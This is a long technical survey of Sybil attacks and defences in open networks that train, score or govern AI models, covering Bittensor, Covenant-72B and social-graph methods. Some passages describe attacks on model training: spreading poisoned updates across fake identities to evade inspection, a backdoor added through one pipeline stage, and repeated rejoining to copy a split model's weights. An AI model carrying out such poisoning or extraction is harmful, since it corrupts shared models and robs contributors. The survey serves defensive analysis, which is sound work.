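# Sybil resistance for open networks that train or govern AI systems

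## What a Sybil attack is and what it can capture in an open AI network

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants in a computer network. Many networks give every participant a vote, a share of a reward or a place in an average, so an actor with a hundred accounts can collect a hundred of each. The problem is old in file-sharing systems, anonymity networks and online polls. It now arises in AI because some groups train large models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet, and because developers let public votes and ratings influence how models behave.

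In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) define an identity as whatever a system recognises and treats as a distinct participant, such as an account, a cryptographic key or a node (a machine on the network). An entity is the party in control, which may be a person, a firm, or a group acting as one. A Sybil identity is one of several identities that the same entity secretly runs. If a university openly registers ten machines in its own name, they are not Sybil identities, because the university isn't hiding that it controls them.

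In an open network, which anyone can join without approval, software can count identities but cannot directly count the entities behind them. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run to which outsiders contributed 330 nodes. Their join requests came from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which got in. None of these figures is a count of people or firms, because one person can rent machines at several addresses and one office can put several machines behind a single address.

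John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term "Sybil attack" in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Brian Zill had suggested the name, after Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a psychiatric patient said to have many personalities.

### Douceur's argument

Douceur asked whether a computer with no prior knowledge of the others on a network can tell that two identities belong to two different entities. His model favors the defender by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a bounded time and that nobody can block communication. Each honest entity presents one identity, while dishonest entities can do anything their resources allow. An identity can be just the fingerprint of a cryptographic key, which anyone can generate at will.

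A computer deciding whether to accept an identity can rely on a trusted authority, its own tests, or the word of identities it has already accepted. Without an authority, it has only the last two. Two entities can prove they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, so every test measures resources. The computer can demand a reply within a short window, which uses bandwidth. It can require each identity to store a large block of random data and produce excerpts on request. It can also set a puzzle that requires finding an input that contains a number the computer has just picked and whose hash (a scrambled digest of fixed length) ends in a given count of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected search, while checking an answer takes one calculation. Proof of work, the method behind Bitcoin, uses puzzles of this kind.

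Such tests fail when participants have unequal resources. An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network would admit can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If the network requires eight graphics processors to join, someone who owns eighty can pass as ten participants.

Resource tests fail to limit fake identities when they happen one after another. An entity can pass, free its hardware and pass again under a new name, as often as it likes. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the challenger can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data indefinitely. But the test then occupies most of the disk space that participants were supposed to contribute to the network's real work.

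Vouching does not stop an attacker from creating fake identities. Suppose a computer accepts any newcomer for whom q accepted identities vouch. Then q dishonest entities, or fewer if they have the resources to pass as q, can vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even a single attacker with minimal hardware can get multiple identities accepted by showing a different one to each group of q testers. With 10,000 honest participants and q set at 100, the attacker can get 100 identities accepted.

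The damage affects everything the network uses identities for. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad entity can present g identities, the system can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. When g is ten, a tolerance of one in three falls to one in thirty. Douceur concluded that resource tests and vouching work only if all entities have nearly identical resources, they all test all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of failures in the whole system. He considered none of these conditions realistic at large scale.

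Douceur's argument applies only to strangers. He deliberately left direct physical links out of his model because such a link already amounts to a centrally supplied identification, and he warned that a central authority often enters a system unnoticed. For example, a system that identifies machines by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns the addresses. Agora also relies on a central authority. Avraham and colleagues call their run permissionless, but a single service, the Authorizer, admits each node and signs the credential that other nodes check. It tests for adequate hardware, unmodified software, a reachable connection and a valid login, but none of these checks, as they describe them, establishes that two accounts belong to two people.

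### How strangers train and steer a model

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the model predicts text well. In a shared run many peers do this at once, each on its own hardware. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the recipe for one such run that anyone could join, and the core of it is short:

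1. Every peer starts the round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Peer r trains alone for some steps (30 in this run) on its assigned portion of the data and ends with slightly different parameters, θᵣ.
3. It sends out the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. Engineers call this a pseudo-gradient, because it stands in for the gradient, the direction of adjustment, in ordinary training.
4. All peers take the average Δ of the R pseudo-gradients in the round and move to θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the step.

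Agora instead splits the model into seven consecutive stages. Each machine holds only one stage, and machines with the same stage average their parameters from time to time. Both designs average contributions across identities at some point.

People also steer models without training anything themselves, in ways that again involve counting identities. Visitors to a public leaderboard compare two answers and vote for the better one, and the votes set the ranking. Users rate a chatbot's replies, and developers train the next version on the ratings. Companies and governments hold consultations on the rules a model should follow, and some networks let contributors vote on budgets or on whether to adopt a new version of the model.

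### What there is to capture

Most obviously, a Sybil attack can capture influence over the model itself. In a plain average, each of R identities has weight 1/R, so an entity that controls k of them has weight k/R. The same holds in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals train a shared model on records that never leave the building. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that the usual rules weight participants by their number or by the amount of data they declare, so extra identities directly add weight.

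If a network simply averages its peers' updates, an attacker needs no Sybil identities, because one peer can send an update large enough to move the average anywhere. Sybil identities become useful once the network limits or inspects the size of each update. To shift the average of 100 peers by an amount v, an attacker with one identity has to send an update that deviates by 100v, which stands out. With 25 identities, each update needs to deviate by only 4v. The usual purpose would be poisoning, which means sending harmful data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves.

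A Sybil attacker can also capture payments, which can attract people who have no interest in the model. Covenant-72B used a blockchain protocol to reward peers for contributing. If a network pays every identity that submits acceptable work, one participant can do the work once and submit copies under ten names.

Participants in a network can vote on which model it accepts. Classical voting protocols for a fixed list of voters remain safe as long as fewer than a third of them are faulty. If entry is free, an attacker facing 100 honest voters can reach that third by adding 50 Sybil identities. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) addresses this by weighting votes by reputation, which participants earn through useful contributions. A new identity starts with a reputation of 0.5, close to the minimum, and the design beat three alternatives in the paper's own simulation of a Sybil attack. But an attacker who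 can create unlimited free identities can still accumulate any amount of voting weight, so the network also needs a way to limit the number of identities.

Reputation is also worth capturing for its own sake, and when identities are free, a participant with a bad record can leave and return with a clean one. AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, may soon carry such records. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8004, an Ethereum blockchain standard that provides registries of agents' identities, reputations and validations.

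An attacker can also target the model's weights, if the project means to keep them inside the network and charge for their use. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a "piecewise Sybil attack" on a model split into stages, as in Agora. The attacker holds a machine in one stage, leaves, and rejoins under a new name until it has copied every stage. If it controls a fraction p of all nodes and each of S stages exists in b copies, its chance of having seen every stage after T time steps is roughly (pbT)^S. Success becomes likely as T approaches 1/(pb), which is about a hundred time steps if the attacker controls one node in a thousand and each stage has ten copies.

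Their remedy makes stolen parts of the model hard to combine, but doesn't stop attackers from creating fake identities. Neighbouring stages periodically apply random transformations that cancel out between them at any one moment, but not between copies taken at different times. When the researchers tried to repair a model assembled from mismatched copies, they needed at least 60% of the training text required to start from scratch.

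### When an attack pays

Douceur showed that an open network cannot guarantee one identity per entity. In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine argue that exploiting this is worthwhile only when the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of identities, exceeds a critical value that depends on the application. By their analysis, successful attacks can be expensive in many applications even where nothing prevents them.

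In general, a Sybil attack is profitable when an entity's gain from k identities, G(k), exceeds the cost of creating and maintaining them, C(k). For someone who would otherwise have joined honestly with one identity, the extra gain, G(k) − G(1), must exceed the extra cost, C(k) − C(1).

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, model a Sybil attack as a game in which each player first chooses how many identities to create, at a fixed cost each, and then plays. In a made-up example, a network splits 10,000 tokens equally among all identities every round, and 100 honest participants have one identity each. A newcomer with k identities receives 10,000 × k/(k + 100) tokens. If each identity costs 10 tokens per round, the newcomer does best with about 216 identities, earning about 4,700 tokens after costs, compared with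 89 from using one identity. Each honest participant then receives 32 tokens, rather than the 99 they would receive if the newcomer used one identity.

Raising the price of an identity to about 97 tokens makes a second one unprofitable, but honest participants pay that price too, and it takes 98% of the 99 tokens they earn. A flat fee can therefore deter Sybil identities here only by making honest participation nearly worthless. To avoid this, the network has to either charge only for second identities, which requires telling them apart from first ones, or change the reward rule.

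Creating k identities can cost less than k times as much as creating one, because identities can share a resource. Maleki and colleagues model this cost. Suppose a phone number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has further costs of c. Then k accounts cost K × ⌈k/m⌉ + kc, where the brackets mean rounding up. A designer who overlooked sharing might assume k(K + c). If numbers cost $1 and verify five accounts each, and other costs are 10 cents per account, a hundred accounts cost $30 instead of $110. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues find that the naive estimate overstates an attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. In 2023 the anonymity network Tor raised the number of relays it permits per internet address. In their model, going from two to eight cut the cost of one kind of attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how the price of an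 address compares with that of a relay.

A defence can raise C(k) by demanding computation, locked-up tokens (stake) or a credential that each person can obtain only once. It can also flatten G(k) so that extra identities bring no further gain. A rule is called false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under additional identities, though Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that some such rules fail once an entity can credibly commit in advance to how its Sybil identities will act.

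The remaining option is to detect Sybil identities and remove them, which reduces the attacker's gain and forces the attacker to spend resources replacing them. Looking for identities that send similar updates catches mainly careless attackers. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* describes an attacker who may send the same update from every identity or alter each one slightly so that no two look alike.

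### Collusion, bribery and a single bad participant

Ten people who each hold one genuine identity and agree to vote the same way are colluding, but none of their identities is a Sybil, so a perfect uniqueness check would pass all ten. An outsider can also buy this cooperation by bribing real participants for their votes. Bribery becomes more like a Sybil attack when the sellers hand over their keys, because the buyer then runs the accounts itself.

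A single participant with one identity can also do serious harm. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attacker who controls one middle stage of a model during post-training. The attacker prepares a backdoored version offline, then adds the backdoor to the shared model step by step. The attacker never sees the model's input or output text.

How much these distinctions matter depends on the defence. A rule for averaging updates treats ten colluding peers the same as ten Sybil identities, so a rule that withstands one group also withstands the other. For a credential system, they are entirely different cases. An attacker also has to find and pay accomplices, any of whom may talk, but controls Sybil identities directly.

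## Influence in proportion to a scarce resource

Douceur's resource tests are pass-or-fail, so an entity with enough hardware can pass many times and collect a full vote each time. Bitcoin, which launched in 2009, avoids this problem by not counting participants. Its miners search for solutions to hash puzzles like the ones Douceur described, and whoever finds one first adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and collects a reward. Each guess has the same chance of success, so a miner who makes 10% of all guesses wins about 10% of the blocks, whether it uses one key or a thousand.

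Proof of stake uses tokens in place of guesses. Participants lock up some of the network's own currency, and each gets influence in proportion to the amount. In the earlier example, a network split 10,000 tokens equally among identities each round, and a newcomer did best with about 216 identities. If the network instead splits the payment in proportion to stake, and the newcomer and the 100 others each lock up 50 tokens, the newcomer receives 99 tokens per round whether it uses one identity or 216. If each identity still costs 10 tokens per round, adding a second one loses the newcomer 10 tokens per round.

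Both methods also prevent the reuse that defeated Douceur's tests. A guess includes the miner's public key, so it counts for only one identity, and a token that backs one identity can't back another at the same time.

### Why the reward has to be proportional

Suppose a network has 16 identical machines. One miner owns four of them, and twelve other miners own one each. The table shows the large miner's share of the reward under three rules.

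| Reward grows with | Large miner as one identity | Large miner as four identities |
|---|---|---|
| the number of machines | 4/16 = 25% | 4/16 = 25% |
| the square root of that number | 2/14 = 14% | 4/16 = 25% |
| the square of that number | 16/28 = 57% | 4/16 = 25% |

The large miner gains by splitting into several identities under the square-root rule. Under the squares rule it would lose by splitting, but four miners with one machine each could raise their joint share from 25% to 57% by posing as one miner. Only the proportional rule gives miners no reason to split or combine identities.

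Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved that this holds in general. They considered every rule that turns a list of miners' computing power into a list of expected, non-negative rewards for one block, and they imposed four conditions:

- Rewards depend on computing power and not on names.
- The rewards add up to the whole block reward.
- No miner can gain by dividing its computing power among several identities.
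- No group of miners can merge, share the proceeds in proportion to what each contributed, and leave every member better off.

The proportional rule is the only one that meets all four conditions. The proof starts with m machines owned by m different miners, who each receive 1/m of the reward under the first two conditions. If one miner instead owned four of the machines and received more than 4/m, four single-machine miners could merge and all gain. If it received less, it could split into four identities and collect 4/m. The proof then extends this step by step to networks with several large miners.

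The theorem assumes that miners care only about their average reward. But a small Bitcoin miner might wait years for a first reward, and most people would accept a lower average to avoid that. Chen and colleagues showed that if miners are risk-averse and each block's reward goes to a single winner, every rule that pays anything breaks one of the conditions. For example, if half a reward is worth 71% as much to a miner as a whole one, two equal miners who merge and split their rewards are each about 41% better off, because they win twice as often.

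This is why miners form pools, in which they act as one large miner and share the income. In 2019 the largest pool had roughly 20% of Bitcoin's computing power. Chen and colleagues also found that a network can remove the incentive to pool by collecting many solutions to easier puzzles, using them to estimate each miner's computing power, and dividing every block's reward accordingly.

The theorem also leaves out costs, which can give people other reasons to split. *Consolidation incentives in Orbit/Vorbit SSF*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, discusses operators who may prefer many small validators (the identities that hold stake) to a few large ones, because they can then catch a faulty setup while it threatens only a small part of their stake. Ethereum would be more secure with fewer, larger validators, so the post considers paying operators to consolidate. Such a payment departs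 from strict proportionality by favoring large holdings.

### What a scarce resource can guarantee

*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) studies protocols whose participants are unknown, come and go as they please, and use as many identities as they like. It proves that without some limit tied to a resource, no such protocol can guarantee that honest participants agree even on a single value. An open network therefore needs a resource such as computing power or stake, but its level of protection also depends on other conditions.

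If messages always arrive within a known time, some protocols can withstand attackers who hold less than half of the resource. If delays can be unexpectedly long, the limit for proof of stake falls to one third, and every honest participant with locked tokens has to stay online. If honest participants can drop out, no protocol works reliably under such delays, even without attackers, because nobody can tell an absent participant from a slow connection.

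Stake is vulnerable because the ledger that the tokens protect also records who owns them. An attacker can buy old keys from people who have sold their tokens and no longer care about the keys, then write an alternative history in which those keys still control the network. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that proof-of-stake protocols are open to this "long-range attack" unless they use special cryptography, such as keys that expire or calculations that take a fixed amount of time.

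Some people argue that proof of stake isn't really open, because a newcomer has to get tokens from an existing holder. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden disagree, arguing that buying tokens on an exchange is no harder than buying specialized mining hardware. But the ease of buying tokens also makes it easy for a rich buyer to acquire a lot of influence. Their guarantees assume that attackers hold less than a half or a third of the resource, and weighting by stake doesn't stop any one holder from reaching that share.

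### How Bittensor scores AI work

Bittensor applies stake-weighting to AI. It is a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work in its own token, TAO, and it hosted the Covenant-72B training run. It is divided into subnets, separate marketplaces for different kinds of AI work, where miners do the work and validators score it. Other token holders can delegate tokens to a validator, which adds to its stake and earns them a share of its income.

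A procedure called Yuma Consensus turns the scores into payments. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the formulas:

1. Each validator i gives each miner j a score, Wᵢⱼ.
2. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. This is roughly a median in which each validator counts in proportion to its stake Sᵢ.
3. The software cuts any score above this ceiling down to the ceiling.
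4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's stake and adds up the results to get the miner's total, Rⱼ. The miner's share of the miners' pay is Rⱼ divided by the sum of all miners' totals.
5. It pays validators according to their "bonds", a running average of how much stake each has put behind each miner through its scores. Scores above the ceiling count for less, so validators earn most by consistently backing miners whom the majority of stake also rewards.

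When Lui and Sun collected their data, miners and validators each received 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner received 18%. Since October 2026, owners have been able to adjust this split within limits.

Suppose honest validators hold 60% of the stake and score a good miner 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. An attacker with the other 40% owns the bad miner and scores it 1 and the good one 0. Without the ceiling, the bad miner would collect 46% of the pay. The ceiling cuts the attacker's score of 1 to 0.1, so the bad miner collects about 16%. Spreading the attacker's stake over 400 validators doesn't change this result, because every step adds up stake regardless of the number of keys. But if the attacker holds 60% and the honest validators 40%, the ceiling for the good miner drops to zero and the bad miner collects all the pay.

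Bittensor's documentation page *Yuma Consensus* describes the validators with the most stake as the most trusted. Bittensor says the method resists manipulation only when the majority of stake is honest, but even an honest majority may not be enough. In simulations for *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, the paper behind the method, Luus, Steeves and colleagues found that an attack could succeed with 40% of the stake and 25% of the utility (the value of miners' work).

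Stake-weighting also covers only the validators. Each subnet needs its own defence against miners who submit copied work under several names. One example is Gauntlet, which scored peers in the Covenant-72B run.

### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun measured how concentrated this power was, using 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. The top 1% held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

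These figures include miners, who have little need for stake because only validators' stake counts in scoring. Stake was less concentrated among validators alone, but the top 1% still held a median of 66% of it. Concentration tended to be lower in larger and older subnets.

Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards were more closely correlated with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their trust scores (0.1 to 0.3), and concluded that the network underpays quality. This evidence is weaker because the formula for miners' pay doesn't include their own stake. The correlation may arise partly from successful miners leaving their earnings locked up.

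Wallet data may also misstate how concentrated ownership is. Real ownership would be more concentrated if one person owns many wallets, and less concentrated if a company holds tokens in one wallet for thousands of customers. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, and their data end the day before a major redesign. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among subnets. The redesign gave each subnet its own token, called alpha, and shifted that decision to the market.

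Far fewer figures have been published for the redesigned network. Bittensor's *Releases*, a list of its software upgrades, reports that nearly half of all TAO was in the "root" network as of July 2026. Root is a subnet with a limited number of places, which go to the validators with the most stake. The figure doesn't show how many people own those tokens. The same list announces an optional scoring method, Null Consensus, in which miners' rewards follow the single validator with the highest stake.

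Lui and Sun propose making majorities harder to assemble by ignoring any stake above a cap, set at the level that 88% of wallets fall below. In their data, this raises the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But they apply the cap to existing wallets, and large holders would have a reason to open more. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, someone with 50,000 tokens counts for 1,000 in one wallet and for the full 50,000 if they split them evenly across fifty. Their alternatives, which give each additional token less weight, also reward splitting, as the square-root rule does. A network can't reduce the power of large holders this way unless it can tell who owns which wallets.

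### The Covenant AI dispute

On April 9, 2026, Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Covenant AI was one of Bittensor's most prominent developers. It had built Covenant-72B and, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), ran three subnets. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, retiring its infrastructure without agreement, and timing large token sales to put pressure on the company.

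Dare also alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the "triumvirate", three people who jointly hold the keys for upgrading the network, and called the arrangement "decentralization theatre". TAO fell 15% within two hours.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied the accusations the next day. Steeves claimed to have no ability to suspend payments and no privileges beyond those of any other holder. Steeves said the subnets weren't running, which was the reason for selling some of their tokens, and that the sales came to less than 1% of Steeves's investment in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism, but said Dare had remained a moderator. Steeves did not respond to the claim about controlling the triumvirate.

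The two sides' accounts of the payments may describe the same events. Steeves acknowledged that the sales affected what the subnets received, as all purchases and sales on Bittensor do. A large enough holder can therefore cut a subnet's income by selling, without special access or Sybil identities.

The triumvirate's keys are a separate source of power. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation and can authorize any change to the protocol. A version of Bittensor's documentation from February 2026, two months before the dispute, called this model "centralized", and the developers were already working on a replacement. The network's documents therefore support Dare's claim that a few people controlled upgrades, but they don't show that Steeves controlled the other key holders. Stake-weighting could not have prevented that control over upgrades, because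 the keys work regardless of who holds the stake.

### Bittensor's governance since the dispute

The triumvirate still had to approve upgrades in August 2026, as a RaoFoundation release note shows. Under an earlier system, proposals also needed a majority in a "Senate". Each senator needed more than 2% of all stake, so there could be at most 49. Developers have since removed the Senate, and as of mid-2026 token holders had no on-chain vote.

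On the evening of Covenant's announcement, Steeves proposed tying subnet ownership to locked tokens, and the rule took effect in July. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that locked tokens build up "conviction" over time, reaching about 63% of their full value after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Once a subnet is more than a year old, a challenger with enough conviction can take it over.

An update in August required a challenger to reach 18% of the subnet's eligible tokens with a single key. In a subnet with a million such tokens, a challenger who locks up 200,000 would reach that level after about 99 days, but would also have to beat the current owner, whose locked tokens count in full immediately. Splitting the tokens among several keys only makes a takeover harder, so the rule resists Sybil identities, but it gives the subnet to whoever can lock up the most tokens.

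Bittensor also plans a new system for approving upgrades. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that it was due in summer 2026. According to Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), it was not yet in use in early August, and no upgrade listed through October introduces it. Under the plan, a selected group of up to 20 people could make proposals, and two of the triumvirate's three members would have to approve each one. A second body of up to 32 voters would then have one to two days to block the proposal with 51% of votes. Otherwise, it would take effect automatically.

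Sixteen of the 32 seats would go to the accounts with the most stake and sixteen to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. Stake would decide who gets the first sixteen seats, but each member would have one vote, which would bring back the weakness in Douceur's yes-or-no tests. If an account needed 0.9% of the stake to win a seat, someone with 5% could split it among five accounts and take as many as five seats.

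## Trust that spreads through a network of relationships

Stake and computing power are for sale, so an attacker can buy as much influence as it can afford. Trust between people is harder to buy in bulk, and *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) bases its defence on that difference. An attacker can create a million accounts and link them to one another, but it can link one to an honest person only by winning that person's trust.

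Yu and colleagues treat the participants as a network, with a link between any two people who know each other well and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. An attack edge is a link between an honest participant and a Sybil identity. The number of attack edges depends on how many honest people the attacker has fooled, and it doesn't grow when the attacker adds accounts. A large group of Sybil identities is therefore connected to the rest of the network by only a few links.

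Random walks can expose such a bottleneck. A random walk starts at one account, follows a randomly chosen link to a neighbour, and repeats this from each account it reaches. In a network with n accounts and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most gl/n. With a million accounts, 1,000 attack edges and ten steps, that probability is at most 1%.

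The walks must also be long enough to reach honest strangers. A network's mixing time is the number of steps after which a walk's position hardly depends on where it started. Yu and colleagues assumed that honest social networks are "fast mixing", meaning their mixing time grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts.

### How many Sybil identities get through

SybilGuard works without a central computer that sees the whole network. Each account decides in advance which link a walk through the network will leave by, based on the link it arrived by. Two walks that cross the same link in the same direction therefore follow the same path from there on. An account accepts a stranger only if their walks meet.

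All walks that come from Sybil identities through one attack edge merge into a single path and differ only in how many steps they have left. If walks have w steps, one attack edge can therefore admit at most w Sybil identities. But short walks rarely meet in a large network. In a simulated network of a million people, Yu and colleagues needed walks of about 2,000 steps, so each attack edge could admit up to about 2,000 Sybil identities.

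*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced each long walk with many short ones and cut the number of Sybil identities admitted per attack edge to about ten. An attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber a million honest accounts, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. For n honest accounts, the number of Sybil identities per attack edge grows with √n log n under SybilGuard and with log n under SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues also proved that any method based on mixing time must admit at least a constant number per attack edge, so no such method can beat SybilLimit by more than a factor of log n.

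A company that runs a social network can see all the links, which makes a simpler method possible. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, introduced SybilRank, which ranks accounts by how likely they are to be fake:

1. Staff check a few accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among the genuine ones.
2. In each round, every account passes on all its trust, in equal parts, to its neighbours.
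3. The process stops after about log n rounds, before the trust has spread evenly.
4. The software divides each account's trust by its number of links and sorts the accounts by the result. Staff then inspect the bottom of the list.

Suppose four honest people, Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, all know one another, and four Sybil accounts are all linked to one another. Dan has accepted a friend request from one of the Sybils, which is the only attack edge. Staff give Ann 260 units of trust. After three rounds, the trust has spread like this:

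| Account | Links | Trust | Trust per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 48 | 16 |
| Ben and Cat (each) | 3 | 58 | 19 |
| Dan | 4 | 66 | 16 |
| Sybil linked to Dan | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Other three Sybils (each) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

All four Sybils rank below all four people. SybilRank stops early because, if the rounds went on indefinitely, every account would end up with 10 units per link and the ranking would be useless. The ranking also depends on attack edges being scarce. If each Sybil befriends a different person, then after three rounds one Sybil ties with Ben, Cat and Dan for first place, and Ann ties with the other three Sybils for last.

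Cao and colleagues proved that if an attacker places g attack edges at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of Sybils that outrank honest accounts grows no faster than g log n. Attackers do better if they find out which accounts received the initial trust and befriend people close to them. In simulations, this targeting made SybilRank less accurate, though it held up better than the five rival methods.

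### SybilRank at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, using a snapshot from August 2011 with 11 million users and 1.4 billion links. Tuenti employed 14 people full-time to review accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

The researchers first removed the links of accounts with extremely high friend counts and set aside very new users. They then split the network into 595 communities and inspected four accounts in each to choose where to place the initial trust.

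Staff inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the resulting list, and all were fake. Higher up, they checked 100 random accounts out of every 50,000. About 90% of the lowest-ranked 200,000 accounts were fake, and above them the share fell abruptly to about 50%, then to 10%. Cao and colleagues estimated that reviewing those 200,000 accounts would take 570 hours of work and uncover about 180,000 fakes, while finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

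SybilRank clearly helped Tuenti's staff find fakes faster. The number it missed is unknown because Tuenti kept the total number of fake accounts confidential. Cao and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in the list to fakes that had befriended many real users and so ranked high. Tuenti also suited the method unusually well because people could join only by invitation, so every fake account was linked to at least the account that invited it.

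A later method, *Integro*, tries to correct for fakes that have real friends by predicting which real users are likely to befriend fakes and giving their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision (the share of flagged accounts that are really fake). SybilRank was already about 90% right at the bottom of the 2011 list, so a tenfold gain must come from higher up the list or from a later state of the network.

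### Real networks mix slowly

SybilLimit's developers tested it on three real networks and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim (2010), in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, measured mixing directly and found that walks had to be much longer. Even by a lenient standard, walks needed 100 to 400 steps on Facebook, YouTube and DBLP (a network of computer science co-authors). On the blogging site LiveJournal, they needed 1,500 to 2,500.

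The earlier tests had removed people with few links before measuring. When Mohaisen and colleagues did the same to DBLP, mixing improved a lot, but the network shrank from 615,000 people to 145,000. A defence that removes these people shuts out about three-quarters of the honest participants, even when there is no attack.

Longer walks would include these people but weaken the protection. SybilLimit admits roughly as many Sybil identities per attack edge as its walks have steps, so 100-step walks admit about 100 instead of ten. In the earlier example with a million accounts and 1,000 attack edges, the upper limit on the chance of crossing into the Sybil region rises from 1% to 40% at 400 steps. At 1,000 steps the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

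Mixing time describes the worst possible starting point. Mohaisen and colleagues found that walks from most accounts mix faster, though most still needed more than the 10 to 15 steps that SybilLimit used. They also found that networks of people who really know each other, such as co-authors, tend to mix more slowly than looser online networks. This is a problem for the whole approach, because close acquaintance should make attack edges hard to get.

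Slow mixing results from communities, groups with many links inside and few to the outside. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) showed that the various methods all essentially rank accounts by how well connected they are to a trusted one. They therefore can't distinguish an honest group with few links to the trusted account's community from a group of Sybils. An attacker who understands this can make a Sybil group resemble an honest community.

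SybilRank places initial trust in chosen accounts in every large community, which improved its accuracy in simulations. But Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) point out in *SoK*, a reassessment of the field, that this approach has no firm guarantee. If one of the chosen accounts is next to the Sybil region, much of its trust may flow to Sybils.

### Sybil accounts with real friends

The assumption that attack edges are scarce held up less well. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang and colleagues (2011) studied Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, whose operator gave them full access to its data. Sybil accounts there did not form tight clusters. According to Cao and colleagues, 70% of the fakes Yang's team detected had befriended real users and had no link to any other fake.

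Alvisi and colleagues simulated this pattern on a sample of Facebook's network and tested five methods, including SybilGuard, SybilLimit and the one they recommend, which other researchers devised. They measured how often each method ranked a random honest account above a random Sybil. The five methods scored between 34% and 49%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Two crude checks worked far better on Renren. Yang's team flagged an account when other users accepted fewer than half of its friend requests and hardly any of its friends knew each other. This caught more than 98% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest users. An attacker can defeat both checks by having Sybils befriend one another, but Alvisi and colleagues argue that the checks are still useful because they force the attacker to form the clusters that random walks can find.

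Suppose real users accept one request in ten from a Sybil. For each real friend it gains, the Sybil sends ten requests and has nine refused. To raise its acceptance rate to half, it needs other Sybils to accept eight more requests, for a total of nine accepted out of 18. The Sybil region then has eight internal links for every attack edge.

Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence and a more modest goal for the random walks. Each participant would use the walks to build a list of trustworthy accounts in its own community, rather than to classify everyone in the network. Within a community, mixing is faster and attack edges are easier to notice. This suits someone who needs a few hundred reliable partners, but not a network that has to decide who gets a vote, because each participant ends up with a different list.

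Facebook has also used more than the shape of the network to find fake accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which judges new accounts by whom they send friend requests to and how those people respond. It was good at telling fake accounts from real ones after only a few requests, when an account has too few links for a random walk to reveal much about it.

All these methods depend on how hard it is for an attacker to befriend real people, and this was already easy before language models. *Social Turing Tests*, a study of how well people can spot fake accounts, describes attackers whose Sybils befriend real users convincingly enough to defeat most automated detection. Language models probably make this even easier, since one operator can now keep up friendly conversations from thousands of accounts without hiring anyone to write them. A link that only records an accepted request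 is therefore weak evidence of trust. Links based on meetings in person or years of shared work should be harder to fake, but an open training network whose peers are strangers with rented machines has few of them.

### Which reputation scores can withstand Sybil identities

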